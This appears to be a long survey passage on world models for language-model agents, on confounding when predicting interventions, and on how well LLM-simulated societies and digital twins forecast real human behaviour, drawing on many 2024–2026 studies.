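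Predictions about conversations are harder to score than predictions about Othello or Manhattan, because several replies may be equally reasonable. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trained a model to predict, among other things, what a user would say next. The model learned to consider several plausible replies in its reasoning, but it had to commit to one, which the researchers compared with the real reply. A good model of a user can score badly on such a test if the user happens to say something else.

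Researchers can check a model's consistency without knowing the right answer. They could give a simulated customer the same facts in two wordings, repeat each version many times, and compare the spread of replies. If the difference in wording carries no information, a large difference in replies suggests a fault in the model. Changes in the order of the facts are harder to judge, because a real customer may react differently if they hear the reason for a price rise before the price. A simulated customer who reacts the same way to both orders could therefore be less realistic.

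## Whether a frozen language model can use a separate model's predictions

A designer who doesn't trust a language model's own knowledge of the world can give it a separate, more accurate predictor. This helps only if the predictions help the language model choose better actions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this with an error-free simulator, and most of the language models did worse with it than without it.

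### A perfect simulator that mostly didn't help

The nine models in the test came from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families and accept images as well as text. The four action tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, reaching a target in a room, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes into place in the puzzle game Sokoban. At each turn, a model could either act or send up to three actions to the simulator and see pictures of the result. The simulator was an exact copy of the task's environment, so inaccurate predictions can't explain any failure in these tasks.

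Each model did the tasks under three conditions: with no information about the simulator, with the option to use it, and with instructions to simulate its actions before taking them.

| Model | Success without simulator | Success with optional simulator | Success with forced simulator | Tasks in which the model used the optional simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
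| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | over 99% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

Optional access to a separate model's predictions lowered success for six of the nine language models and raised it only for the two GPT-5 models. Forced use of the predictions lowered success for all nine. The paper's abstract reports losses of up to 5 percent, but Llama-4-Maverick lost 8 points with optional access, and GPT-5-mini lost 25 points with forced use.

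The models also answered questions about pictures, mostly about how objects are arranged in space. Here the simulator was Wan2.1, a video generator that does make mistakes. Five of the nine models used it on fewer than 1 percent of the questions, and GPT-5 never did. When the models could choose whether to use it, no model's average accuracy changed by more than a percentage point. Qian and colleagues put the misuse of predictions at about 15 percent.

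The GPT-5 family is a weak exception. GPT-5 improved from 77 to 89 percent on the frozen lake and from 6 to 14 percent on Sokoban, but got slightly worse at finding its way around rooms. Its overall gain of one point is about seven tasks, and each model attempted each task only once per condition. Results also vary when the simulator isn't used. On one set of picture questions, GPT-5 never used the simulator, but 6.9 percent of its answers changed from wrong to right when it became available and 6.5 percent changed from right to wrong.

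### Where the process broke down

Qian and colleagues trace the failures to three steps: choosing what to simulate, interpreting the result, and acting on it. They read 60 cases in which the outcome had changed, drew up categories, and had GPT-4o label the rest. GPT-4o's main label matched theirs in 82 percent of the 60 cases.

In the action tasks, models often got stuck in loops or kept replanning without making progress. In tasks with pictures, a vague request produced an ambiguous video, which added to the confusion. Models also tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it, and the video could make a wrong guess look right. The researchers recommend simulating several alternatives and comparing them, as Chae and colleagues' web agent does automatically.

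The turn limit may partly explain why forced use of the simulator lowered scores. Each attempt was limited to 15 turns, including simulated ones. When forced, GPT-4o-mini used 14.4 turns on average and spent 12.3 of them on simulation, which left about two for acting. The paper reports no meaningful difference in the number of turns between conditions, yet GPT-5-mini's average rose from 7.2 without the simulator to 13.3 with forced use. The limit is less likely to explain GPT-4o's 4-point loss with optional access, because it called the simulator only about once every three tasks.

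*World Models Meet Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in a newer model. Gemini-3-Flash often did not use an optional video simulator, and requiring a simulation for every question could lower its accuracy when the video looked plausible but was wrong.

Both experiments require the language model to manage the simulator as well as read its output. In Chae and colleagues' earlier test, GPT-4o chose the right web action much more often when it could read the true result of every candidate. A frozen model can therefore benefit from accurate predictions if a program collects them and presents them together. Knowing when to request a prediction seems to be harder for the model than using one.

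### WorldEvolver gives the memory to the world model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, found that perfect predictions made a frozen agent's actions more accurate and noisy ones made them less accurate. Their system, WorldEvolver, therefore tries to improve the predictions and hold back doubtful ones. One frozen language model plays both the agent and the world model, under different prompts. Each turn has five steps:

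1. The agent drafts an action.
2. The program finds the five past actions that share the most words with the draft. It gives the world model a record of what happened each time, along with a list of written rules.
3. The world model predicts what the agent will observe next.
4. The program passes the prediction on only if the world model's confidence reaches a threshold. The agent then makes its final choice.
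5. The program stores the real result. If the prediction for the chosen action was wrong, a language model writes a rule to correct it.

WorldEvolver predicts what an action will do using text similar to the memories and reflections that Smallville's agents use to decide what to do. Its records of past transitions correspond to observations in Smallville's memory stream, and its rules correspond to reflections. WorldEvolver also tests its rules against later observations, which Smallville does not do with reflections. Each rule starts with an evidence score of 1, which rises when an observation supports the rule and falls when one contradicts it. WorldEvolver leaves a rule out of the prompt once its score drops to zero.

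Confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the world model gave to the n tokens of its prediction:

q = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, q is 0.62, so a threshold of 0.7 would block the prediction. The score measures certainty about wording as well as facts. A household simulator always describes an open fridge in the same way, but a customer can refuse a price rise in many ways. A correct prediction of the refusal could get a low score because each wording is unlikely. Some companies also don't provide their models' token probabilities.

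With Gemma-4-26B, memory raised the share of predictions that matched the next observation word for word from 3.6 to 52.9 percent for household chores and from 0.4 to 51.6 percent for elementary science. Most of the improvement came from the raw records. With rules alone, the figures were only 7.5 and 2.7 percent, though adding rules to the records raised the science figure from 34.7 to 51.6 percent. As in the tests in *From Word to World*, some of the gain probably comes from matching the observations' wording more closely.

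Task success changed much less. The table averages results across two environments and two prompting styles, and a task counts as a success if any of five attempts succeeds.

| What the agent received | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 34.2% | 56.2% |
| All predictions | 36.2% | 53.1% |
| Confident predictions only | 39.0% | 56.1% |

The threshold helped both agents, but for GPT-5.4-mini it only cancelled the harm from unfiltered predictions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this stronger model can already infer most of what the world model would predict. Even Gemma's gain may come partly from the memory, which a designer could have given directly to the agent.

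They also cleared the memory between tasks. For Gemma, exact predictions fell by 9 points on chores and 31 on science, but task success fell by about one point at most. Large gains in prediction can therefore do little to improve an agent's actions. The agent kept its memory across its five attempts at each task, which softened the effect. A wrong prediction also hurts performance only if it changes the agent's action and the agent can't recover.

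### Training an agent to look ahead

*Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a frozen agent with one trained to use a world model's predictions. The world model is a language model fine-tuned on transitions from expert demonstrations and an agent's own attempts. The frozen agent decides how many steps ahead to look, reads the predicted sequence, writes a comment on it and acts.

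The trained version has to learn how far to look, which the demonstrations don't show. The researchers therefore label each recorded situation with the number of steps k that maximises

log P(expert's action | state, k predicted steps) − λk

where λ is the cost of each extra step. Suppose the agent gives the expert's action a probability of 0.30 with no lookahead, 0.50 with one step and 0.55 with three, and λ is 0.1. The scores are −1.20, −0.79 and −0.90, so the label is one step. After learning from these labels, the agent practises in the real environment by reinforcement learning, with a reward for success and a small penalty for every step it looks ahead.

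These are the success rates with Qwen3-8B as the agent:

| Agent | Household chores | Elementary science, new tasks | Web shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no world model | 19.3% | 8.6% | 18.6% |
| Frozen, with lookahead | 41.4% | 19.9% | 25.3% |
| Trained to imitate experts, no lookahead | 70.7% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Trained to use lookahead | 88.6% | 57.0% | 68.1% |

The frozen agent's success on chores more than doubled, despite the results with the perfect simulator. This may be because Qwen3-8B is weak at these tasks without help and its world model had trained on the same environments. In WorldEvolver's tests of this frozen method with an untrained world model, the averages used in the previous table fell from 34.2 to 30.2 percent for Gemma-4-26B and from 56.2 to 47.1 percent for GPT-5.4-mini.

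The trained agent owes much of its success to reinforcement learning, the final stage of training. Without it, the agent scored 71.4 percent on chores, hardly better than plain imitation. Reinforcement learning can also improve agents that have no world model, so some of the 17-point gain may not come from lookahead. The evidence that choosing how far to look ahead matters is stronger. With a fixed lookahead, success peaked at three steps and then fell as the predictions became less accurate. The trained agent did better than any fixed setting and used less computation.

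*Thinking with Imagination* (2026) uses rewards to directly address the model's tendency not to simulate. Training first gives the model a bonus for calling the simulator, so that it learns how to use it. Later, training adds reward when simulating leads to a better answer than answering directly, and subtracts reward when it leads to a worse one.

### One model that predicts and acts

In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one small language model, with 2 billion parameters, to make its own predictions instead of using a separate model's. Before each action, the model writes down what it expects to happen and its chance of success. Fine-tuning on examples of this format wasn't enough, because the model learned to produce forecasts that looked right but had little connection with what followed. The paper calls this the "format-capability gap".

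Their remedy starts earlier in training. They took a body of agent records amounting to 200 billion tokens and inserted, at random points, summaries of what happened later in the same record. Fine-tuning then taught the model to write its forecast in a fixed format. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the model when events it had named actually occurred, and when its stated confidence q was accurate:

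reward for confidence = I − (q − I)²

Here I is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that states 80 percent confidence scores 0.96 if it is right and −0.64 if it is wrong. If it states 30 percent and is wrong, it scores −0.09.

On seven sets of questions that required searching Wikipedia, fine-tuning on forecasts lowered the average score from 38.2 to 37.4 percent when the model had trained on ordinary records, but raised it from 39.9 to 41.8 percent when the records had included the inserted summaries. The full method reached 50.6 percent, compared with 46.1 percent for ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without forecasts. On competition mathematics, the average rose from 28.0 to 29.5 percent.

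These gains are modest for so much extra training, and they come from one small model. The mathematics test also has little to do with predicting a world, since the model mostly predicts the course of its own reasoning there.

### Qwen-AgentWorld tries both arrangements

*Qwen-AgentWorld*, whose models predict what software and websites will do, comes closest to comparing the two designs. In the separate design, a large world model simulates environments in which a smaller agent practises. The agent's weights change during practice, and it doesn't use the world model when it later acts.

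Practice helped more when the simulator was better. On two tests of everyday computer work, Claw-Eval and QwenClawBench, practice with the trained world model raised scores by 4.3 and 7.1 points. With an ordinary language model as the simulator, one score rose by 1.3 points and the other didn't improve. On tasks involving many software tools, practice with the trained simulator alone lowered one score from 32.4 to 31.5 percent and raised another from 21.5 to 24.6. The scores reached 36.1 and 33.8 when the researchers also gave the simulator hidden facts about each environment and instructions to cause particular difficulties, such as intermittent errors.

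An agent can learn useful habits by practising on invented facts. The researchers had the simulator generate search results about fictional facts and withhold full answers, so the agent had to open pages and combine sources. On WideSearch, a test of collecting facts from the real web, this agent scored 50.3 percent, while an agent that practised with a live search engine scored 45.6 percent over the same early stretch of training.

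In the merged arrangement, the agent itself learns to predict the environment's next response, then attempts the agent tasks without any practice at acting.

| Test | Before and after practice in a separate simulator | Before and after learning to predict |
|---|---|---|
| WideSearch | 34.0 → 50.3 | 33.4 → 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval | 65.4 → 69.7 | 53.6 → 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench | 47.9 → 55.0 | 39.8 → 49.4 |

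The merged agent also improved on software engineering, command-line work and function calling. The explicit predictions in its reasoning were right 78.3 percent of the time, up from 69.9 percent before the training. In one mail-server task, the trained agent correctly predicted that a planned fix would fail because the server rejects unknown recipients before it looks up where to send their mail. The untrained agent got the order of these two steps wrong and ran out of time.

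The table doesn't show which arrangement is better. On the two Claw tests, the merged agent gained more but started from a weaker version of the model and finished with lower scores. On WideSearch, both agents started from the same version and the one trained with a separate simulator gained more, but only that agent had practised searching. A developer could also combine the two arrangements by first teaching an agent to predict and then letting it practise in a simulator.

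### A separate model that overrules the agent

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, argue that an agent with real tools gains little from predictions of the tools' output, because it can run the tools. Their separate model instead predicts whether each step the agent proposes will advance the task, and labels the step critical, exploratory or noisy. When it labels a step noisy, it rewrites both the action and the reasoning behind it, and the agent continues from the new version.

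Having an editor correct the agent's steps avoids the difficulty of getting a frozen model to use advice, because the correction replaces the original step. Across six tests of searching, command-line work and programming, this method beat the best alternative by an average of 6.7 points for the smallest agent and 3.2 for the largest. The editor was built from the same model as the largest agent, so greater size can't explain the 3.2-point gain. Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned agents on successful edited runs. Without the editor, these agents scored 2.2 to 2.6 points higher than agents fine-tuned on their own successful runs.

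### Keeping the models apart, training them together or merging them

The simplest arrangement, giving a frozen language model a simulator and letting the model decide when to use it, is also the least effective. Frozen agents do better when a surrounding program requests the predictions, filters them or replaces bad steps. Even then, WorldEvolver's gains were in the weaker of its two agents, and predictions from an untrained world model made both agents worse. The case for adding a predictor to a frozen agent that is already competent is therefore weak.

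The larger gains come from training the agent, but this loses the advantage of leaving the language model unchanged. Whether the world model should then stay separate is still an open question. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026), a survey of robotics, warns that a model trained jointly to predict and to act may generate overly optimistic futures, which its policy then exploits. A separately trained predictor is not rewarded for predicting that the policy will succeed. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) takes the opposite approach and has agents learn inside their own predictions. It argues that a useful world model must predict a future the agent can act on and learn from, but need not reproduce the world itself. That may be enough for an agent completing a task, but a forecaster needs predictions that match the world.

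None of these experiments involved simulated people. Rewards for success and an editor that removes mistakes are both poorly suited to simulating people, because a faithful simulation has to fail where the real person would.

A simulated society can also use a separate model to determine what happens, so that the language model doesn't have to use its predictions as advice. In AgentSociety, the traffic code sets how long a drive takes, and residents find out by making the drive. A trained model of customers could do the same for the café. The language model, acting as the owner, would set the price, the customer model would determine how many people come in, and the owner would then see the sales. The frozen language model would only have to respond to what had happened, as it does with any other event in the simulation.

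## Predicting what happens when something is deliberately changed

Researchers offer simulated societies and trained world models as ways to explore "what if" questions, such as what would happen if a city raised its bus fares. These questions are about an *intervention*, a deliberate change to one part of a system. But the records and text that models learn from mostly describe changes that people made for a reason, and that reason may also have affected what happened next.

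### Bus fares and rising demand

Suppose a bus company raises fares in 80 percent of the months when demand is already growing and 20 percent of other months, because full buses make a rise easier to justify. Demand grows in half of all months, and that growth adds 6 percentage points to the change in ridership. A fare rise by itself subtracts 3 points.

| | Average change in ridership in the company's records | Average change if a coin toss decided the fares |
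|---|---|---|
| Fares go up | +1.8% | 0% |
| Fares stay the same | +1.2% | +3% |

In the records, 80 percent of the months with a fare rise were growing months, so ridership in months with a rise changed by an average of 0.8 × 6 − 3, or +1.8 percent. A model trained on these records would predict slightly more passengers after a fare rise than without one. If a coin toss decided when to raise fares, only half of the months with a rise would be growing months, and comparing months with and without a rise would show the true effect, a loss of 3 percentage points.

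Statisticians call this problem *confounding*: a common cause, here demand, affects both the action and the outcome. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation separates the two columns of the table:

P(next state | state, action) and P(next state | state, do(action))

The first describes what followed the action when people took it for their usual reasons, and the second describes what would follow if someone imposed it regardless of the circumstances. They differ here because the state leaves out demand. If the company had recorded demand, a model could compare months of growing demand only with each other, do the same for months of flat demand, and find a loss of 3 points in both groups.

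### The error that more records can't remove

Song and Cai prove that confounding puts a floor under a model's error. They assume the best possible predictor fitted to passive records, one that gives the exact average outcome for every recorded state and action. When someone intervenes, its average squared error is

unavoidable error + average of (correct average under intervention − average in the records)²

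The unavoidable error is the randomness that would remain even with a correct model of the intervention's effects. The second term comes from confounding. In the bus example, the two averages differ by 1.8 points whether fares go up or stay the same, so the second term is 1.8², or 3.24. More records of the same kind would not reduce it, because the model has already learned the records perfectly.

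Song and Cai also work out a linear case, in which a hidden cause adds directly to the outcome. If γ is the strength of the hidden cause, V describes how it enters the outcome, and μ is how far its average shifts between the records and the intervention, the added squared error is

γ² ‖Vμ‖²

With a strength of 0.5, a shift of 2 and V equal to 1, this is 0.25 × 4, or 1. Doubling either the strength or the shift would raise it to 4.

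The linear case is a slightly odd illustration of confounding. Its proof assumes that the hidden cause averages zero in the records, whatever action people took, but has a different average at the time of the intervention. This fits a city where a large factory opened after the records ended better than one where demand influenced past fares, because setting a fare by coin toss wouldn't change the underlying demand. The general theorem covers both situations, and a forecaster should consider both.

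### How the error travels

A city has many connected parts, so an error about one leads to errors about others. Song and Cai calculate how much of the error reaches a distant part by multiplying the strengths of the links along each path to it, then adding the results for all the paths.

Suppose a model's prediction of ridership is off by 1 unit. Each extra unit of ridership directly brings station cafés 0.5 units of business. It also takes 0.6 units of car traffic off the road, and each of those units would have brought the cafés 0.5 units of business, so the path through traffic contributes −0.6 × 0.5, or −0.3. The two errors partly cancel, and the prediction for the cafés is off by 0.2. If both paths were positive, it would be off by 0.8.

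Societies also have feedback loops. When a bus route loses passengers, the company may run fewer buses, which drives away more passengers. If each lost passenger leads to the loss of another 0.5, an initial error of one passenger grows to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., or 2. If each leads to the loss of another 0.9, the error grows to 10. At 1 or above, it grows without limit. Song and Cai prove a general version of this for linear systems. It applies even to a model with every causal link right, because small errors in how each part behaves still circulate through the loops.

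### Finding the links by acting

Song and Cai's remedy is to link two parts of a system when changes in one repeatedly follow actions in the other. They calculate that if there are 14 real links, and each trial has a 48 percent chance that the system both takes the relevant action and observes the response, 12 trials per link are enough for a 95 percent chance of finding all 14. If the chance per trial is only 13.5 percent, it takes 42 trials per link.

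That guarantee covers only the risk of missing real links. Avoiding false ones requires further assumptions. For example, if the bus company's ridership rose after each of its last ten fare rises, the method could record a false link from higher fares to more passengers. Actions are reliable evidence of causes only when whoever takes them isn't responding to a hidden factor that also affects the outcome.

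On artificial data, where the true links were known, the method found none without interventions. Its score for finding links, on a scale from 0 to 1, reached 0.71 at an intervention rate of 25 percent and levelled off at 0.79. Song and Cai then put causal links into the prompts of language-model agents in four environments:

| Environment | Effect of adding causal links to the prompt |
|---|---|
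| APIBank (calls to software services) | Success rose from 3.6% to 4.6% with links the method found, and to 5.7% with the true links |
| τ-bench (conversations with retail customers) | Success fell by 25 and 10 points in two comparisons |
| ALFWorld (household chores in text) | Success rose by 2 points |
| ScienceWorld (elementary science in text) | The score rose by 2.9 points |

Song and Cai call the software services the clearest success, because the requirements and effects of each call are explicit. But if the 582 runs they report there were split evenly, the three success rates correspond to 7, 9 and 11 tasks out of 194. In the retail conversations, the links helped only after they added a short instruction to stay focused on the customer's main goal. In the household environment, as they raised the share of correct links from none to all, success went from 30 to 45, 20, 35 and 40 percent.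 An agent that does about as well with false links as with true ones is probably ignoring them. Song and Cai describe these tests as diagnostic and don't claim they are large enough to measure the benefit.

### Why a separate model can make the same mistake

The theorem applies to any predictor fitted to passive records, including a separately trained world model. A separate model trained on the bus company's records would still predict a 1.8 percent gain. Yu and colleagues' market model avoids the problem only if its news comes from outside the market.

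Confounding is less of a problem for separately trained models of websites and games because the state they observe is nearly complete. A web page shows most of what determines the result of a click, leaving few hidden causes. The accuracy of these models is therefore weak evidence about how well similar models would predict the effects of a fare rise.

A language model has the same weakness if its training text mainly reports that fares went up as buses filled. *Causal MAS* argues that language models often fail on questions that require causal understanding because they rely on statistical patterns. However, training text also contains explanations and experimental results. A model trained on an economics textbook could predict fewer passengers after a fare rise, even if no bus company's records show such a drop.

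Policy experiments in simulations, such as AgentSociety's test of basic income, remove one source of confounding. The researcher imposes the change, so no hidden factor in the simulation can cause it. But a language model still generates the agents' reactions, which may reflect any confounding in its training text.

Detailed records can greatly reduce the problem. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) studies job training programmes using anonymised tax records of all American adults from 1999 to 2025. People who sign up for training may differ from those who don't; for instance, they may have just lost a job. The researchers trained machine-learning models to predict what participants would have earned without the programme, given their work history, demographics and location. The estimated effect is participants' actual earnings minus the predicted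 earnings.

They checked these estimates against 37 randomised trials. The typical error was comparable to the trials' own and 60 percent lower than that of the simpler statistical methods used in earlier work. This is strong evidence that a separately trained model can estimate an intervention's effects from records, at least when those records capture most of the reasons people took part. (Chetty leads an organisation that uses the method to choose training programmes to invest in.) But the researchers could observe past participants' later earnings because the programmes already existed, and a city considering a fare it has never charged has no such records.

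### A language model predicts survey experiments

The best evidence for the implicit approach comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024). The paper collects 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative American samples, covering 476 effects and 105,165 participants. In such experiments, researchers show randomly chosen groups different material, such as two versions of a message about vaccination, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment prevents hidden causes from influencing which material people see, so the difference between the groups' answers estimates the effect of changing the material.

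Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of people, along with the material and questions from an experiment, and had it simulate their answers. They averaged the answers for each version of the material and took the difference between the averages as the predicted effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, which matched or beat human forecasters. The correlation stayed high for experiments whose results were not public by GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model can't simply have remembered them.

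GPT-4 used no separate world model and had no special training for the task. It had evidently learned a lot about how people respond when someone changes what they read.

A high correlation shows that predictions rise and fall with the real effects, but not whether they are the right size. Predictions of 2, 4 and 6 points correlate perfectly with real effects of 1, 2 and 3, even though each prediction is twice as large as the real effect. Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, writes of the version later published in *Nature* that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A health department could use such predictions to choose the better of two messages, but it would overestimate the campaign's benefit when judging whether it was worth its cost.

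The exaggeration doesn't seem stable enough for researchers to correct it by halving every prediction. In Park and colleagues' interview study, the newer language model exaggerated effects more than the older one, so researchers can't safely use a correction worked out for one model on the next.

Survey experiments are also an unusually favourable test for a language model. The intervention is usually something to read, the outcome is a stated answer soon afterwards, and participants don't affect one another. A fare rise, by contrast, affects household budgets over months, and if some passengers stop travelling, the company may cut services for everyone else.

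### Tests on field experiments and new results

Field experiments, which change something in people's ordinary lives, come closer to the bus company's question. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested whether language models can predict the conclusions of such experiments. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, the test covered 319 published field experiments, and GPT-4 was about 78 percent accurate, with worse results for studies on gender or outside Western countries. GPT-4 chose from a set of possible outcomes, so the score doesn't show whether it could predict the size of an effect. Some of the published results might also have been in its training data.

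Accuracy drops further when the effect of one change depends on another factor. *The AI interviewer* (2026) cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47 percent of the interactions. For example, a main effect might be that higher fares reduce bus travel, and an interaction might be that they do so mostly among car owners. Policymakers often need to know the interaction because it shows who bears the cost of a policy.

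The same paper notes that other researchers warn of confounding when language models stand in for participants. The wording of a prompt can reintroduce it. A real experiment would change a passenger's fare to $4 and leave everything else alone. But if a researcher tells a simulated passenger only that the fare is now $4, the language model may infer that the city has grown richer or that petrol has become more expensive, and change the passenger's circumstances to match.

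*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) ran the strictest test of whether the models had already seen the answers. It used studies that were registered in advance and whose results first appeared in 2026, and only models whose training or knowledge cutoff came before those results. Language models turned the registered plans into forecasting questions, and the models then directly forecast 889 effects from 39 papers.

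The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations, which would be $540 if incomes in a study had a standard deviation of $10,000. The average error was 0.093, and the square root of the average squared error was about 0.15, so a minority of forecasts must have missed by a lot. The forecasts did much better than predicting no effect every time, or predicting the average effect found in the other papers. This comparison matters because even a forecast of zero has a small error when most effects are small.

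A simulation can forecast effects well without simulating individuals accurately. An effect is a difference between two averages, so errors about particular people cancel if they are the same in both groups. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a study which found that "digital twins", simulations of specific people, do not yet replicate those people's views.

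### Learning from experiments

Researchers can also train a language model on the results of interventions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, built a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on these responses made its predictions align 36 percent more closely with the real spread of answers in studies not used in training. Data from randomised experiments avoid the bus company's problem. A separately trained world model could learn from the same data.

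Predictions can also support a real experiment without replacing it. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider simulated participants too unreliable to stand in for people, and study ways to combine model predictions with people's actual responses. One family of methods uses the real responses to correct the predictions:

estimated effect = predicted effect for everyone + (real effect in the trial − predicted effect in the trial)

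Suppose a bus company picks 40 of its 400 routes at random for a trial and raises fares on a random half of them. A language model predicts that the fare rise would lose 6 percent of passengers across all 400 routes and 5 percent on the trial routes, where the real loss is 3 percent. The model's prediction for the trial routes is 2 percentage points too high, so subtracting 2 from its prediction for the whole network gives an estimated loss of 4 percent. This works because the model's tendency to overestimate affects both predictions and cancels out on average. Better predictions make the estimate more precise, but poor ones can make it noisier than the trial alone. The method still needs a randomised trial, which a central bank, for example, can't easily run on a country's interest rate.

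## How well simulated societies and trained models forecast real events

A bus company that raises its fares learns within months whether its forecast was right. Researchers have rarely tested simulated societies this way. When they say that a simulation works, they usually have one of these kinds of evidence, shown here for a simulated café that puts up its prices:

- *Believable behaviour*: the simulated regulars complain about the rise much as real people would.
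- *A known pattern*: students cut back more than office workers, as earlier research on prices and incomes would suggest.
- *A correct prediction*: the designer writes down next month's sales in advance, and the real till agrees.

Only a correct prediction of something not yet known is direct evidence that a simulation can forecast. When a simulation reproduces known patterns, *data leakage* can make it look better at forecasting than it is, because the answers were in the language model's training text. Suppose a model has memorized the winners of 60 out of 100 past two-candidate elections and guesses the other 40 at random. It will get about 80 right, but it will predict only about half of future elections correctly. Leakage affects general findings too. If false political stories spread fastest in a simulated social network, the agents may be behaving like people, or the language model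 may have been trained on the research that reports this pattern.

Testing on events that happened after the training data end removes this kind of leakage, but the designer still knows what happened. Someone who tries ten prompts after an election and reports the one that matched the result hasn't predicted the result. Forecasts are therefore most convincing when published before the event.

### How researchers check their simulations

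*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies in which language-model agents interact to reproduce human social behaviour. Subjective validation was the only kind in 15 of them and the main kind in 22. It includes asking people whether the behaviour looks real and noting that it loosely resembles a well-known social pattern. Some researchers used a language model to judge the realism of language-model agents, which is circular.

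About half of the studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed made some objective comparison with outside evidence, such as real social media posts or the results of experiments on people. These comparisons often revealed differences that human judges had missed, such as agents' messages being longer, more polite and more articulate than real ones. But none of the five kinds of validation they found involved predicting events in advance.

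They recommend judging a simulation by whether it is accurate enough for its intended purpose. If researchers want to know how a recommendation algorithm spreads news, they should compare how often simulated and real users share it, which matters much more than whether the posts sound human. One person classified all the studies, and the counts may not describe the newest work because the search dates from March 2025. The same confusion persists, though. Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026), a Chinese industry overview, describes the MatrAIx project, whose agents acted in line with their assigned personalities in 91.5 percent of cases. That figure measures how well the agents follow instructions, and real people with those personalities might act differently.

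### The same persona in a different format

A simulation's forecast is of little use if it depends on how the designer lays out the prompt. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested for this dependence with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

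*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) ran each condition 30 times, with two copies of the same language model playing ten rounds in each run. Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise their own points. Only the format changed, between plain prose, a descriptive bullet list and a table. The first results appeared in May, and revised figures followed in October.

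| Model | Change in cooperation, May | Largest change between any two formats, October |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points | 75.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 points | 77.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 points | 36.0 points |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | about 1 point | 7.7 points |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 percent of the time when its persona was written in prose and 23.0 percent when it was written as a bullet list. The choice of format might therefore lead a researcher to conclude that strategic agents learn to cooperate or that they don't. Rewording the game's instructions changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 19 points, and changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds changed it by at most about 6.

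Interaction made three of the four models more sensitive to formatting. When GPT-5.2 played against simple programs, such as one that always cooperates, switching from prose to bullets changed its cooperation by an average of 27 points. The change was 75 points when it played against a copy of itself, probably because each player's choices influence the other's. For DeepSeek, interaction reduced the effect by about 9 points. Testing agents one at a time therefore doesn't show how stable a society of them will be.

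Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on regulating AI. They measured how much agents interacted with like-minded others, on a scale from −1 to 1. Rewriting the personas from bullet points to prose changed this measure by 0.194 for GPT-5.2 but only 0.002 for Claude Haiku. Claude Haiku had been the most sensitive model in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model's sensitivity in one simulation may not predict its sensitivity in another.

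The audits themselves produced conflicting results. In May, showing GPT-5.2's agents more posts significantly strengthened the echo chamber, while changing how often agents were active made no significant difference. In October, of the two, only the activity setting mattered. The researchers had revised their experiments in between, so this isn't a straightforward failure to replicate, but it suggests that one audit isn't enough to establish which design choices matter.

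Ye and colleagues want stronger claims to be backed by stronger audits. A few checks are enough for a simulation used only to suggest hypotheses, but one used to inform policy needs many, on several language models. They expect the objection that this costs too much. Larooij and Törnberg's example of a small simulation has 100 agents and makes 100,000 short calls to a language model. At OpenAI's cheapest price in 2025, one run would have cost about $5, and thirty runs of each of ten variants about $1,500. Many laboratories could afford that, but a stronger model or agents with long memories would cost far more.

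An audit tests stability, but a stable simulation can still be wrong. These experiments didn't compare the agents with human players, so DeepSeek may have made the same mistakes in every format.

### Digital twins, person by person

In the interview study, *digital twins* (simulations of specific people) predicted those people's answers to a standard survey with accuracy fairly close to the people's own consistency when they answered it twice. The Twin-2K-500 dataset covers more than 2,000 Americans who each answered over 500 questions. In its first test, the twins predicted withheld answers with 72 percent accuracy, which was 88 percent of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers. The test didn't compare the twins with simulations given only demographic information.

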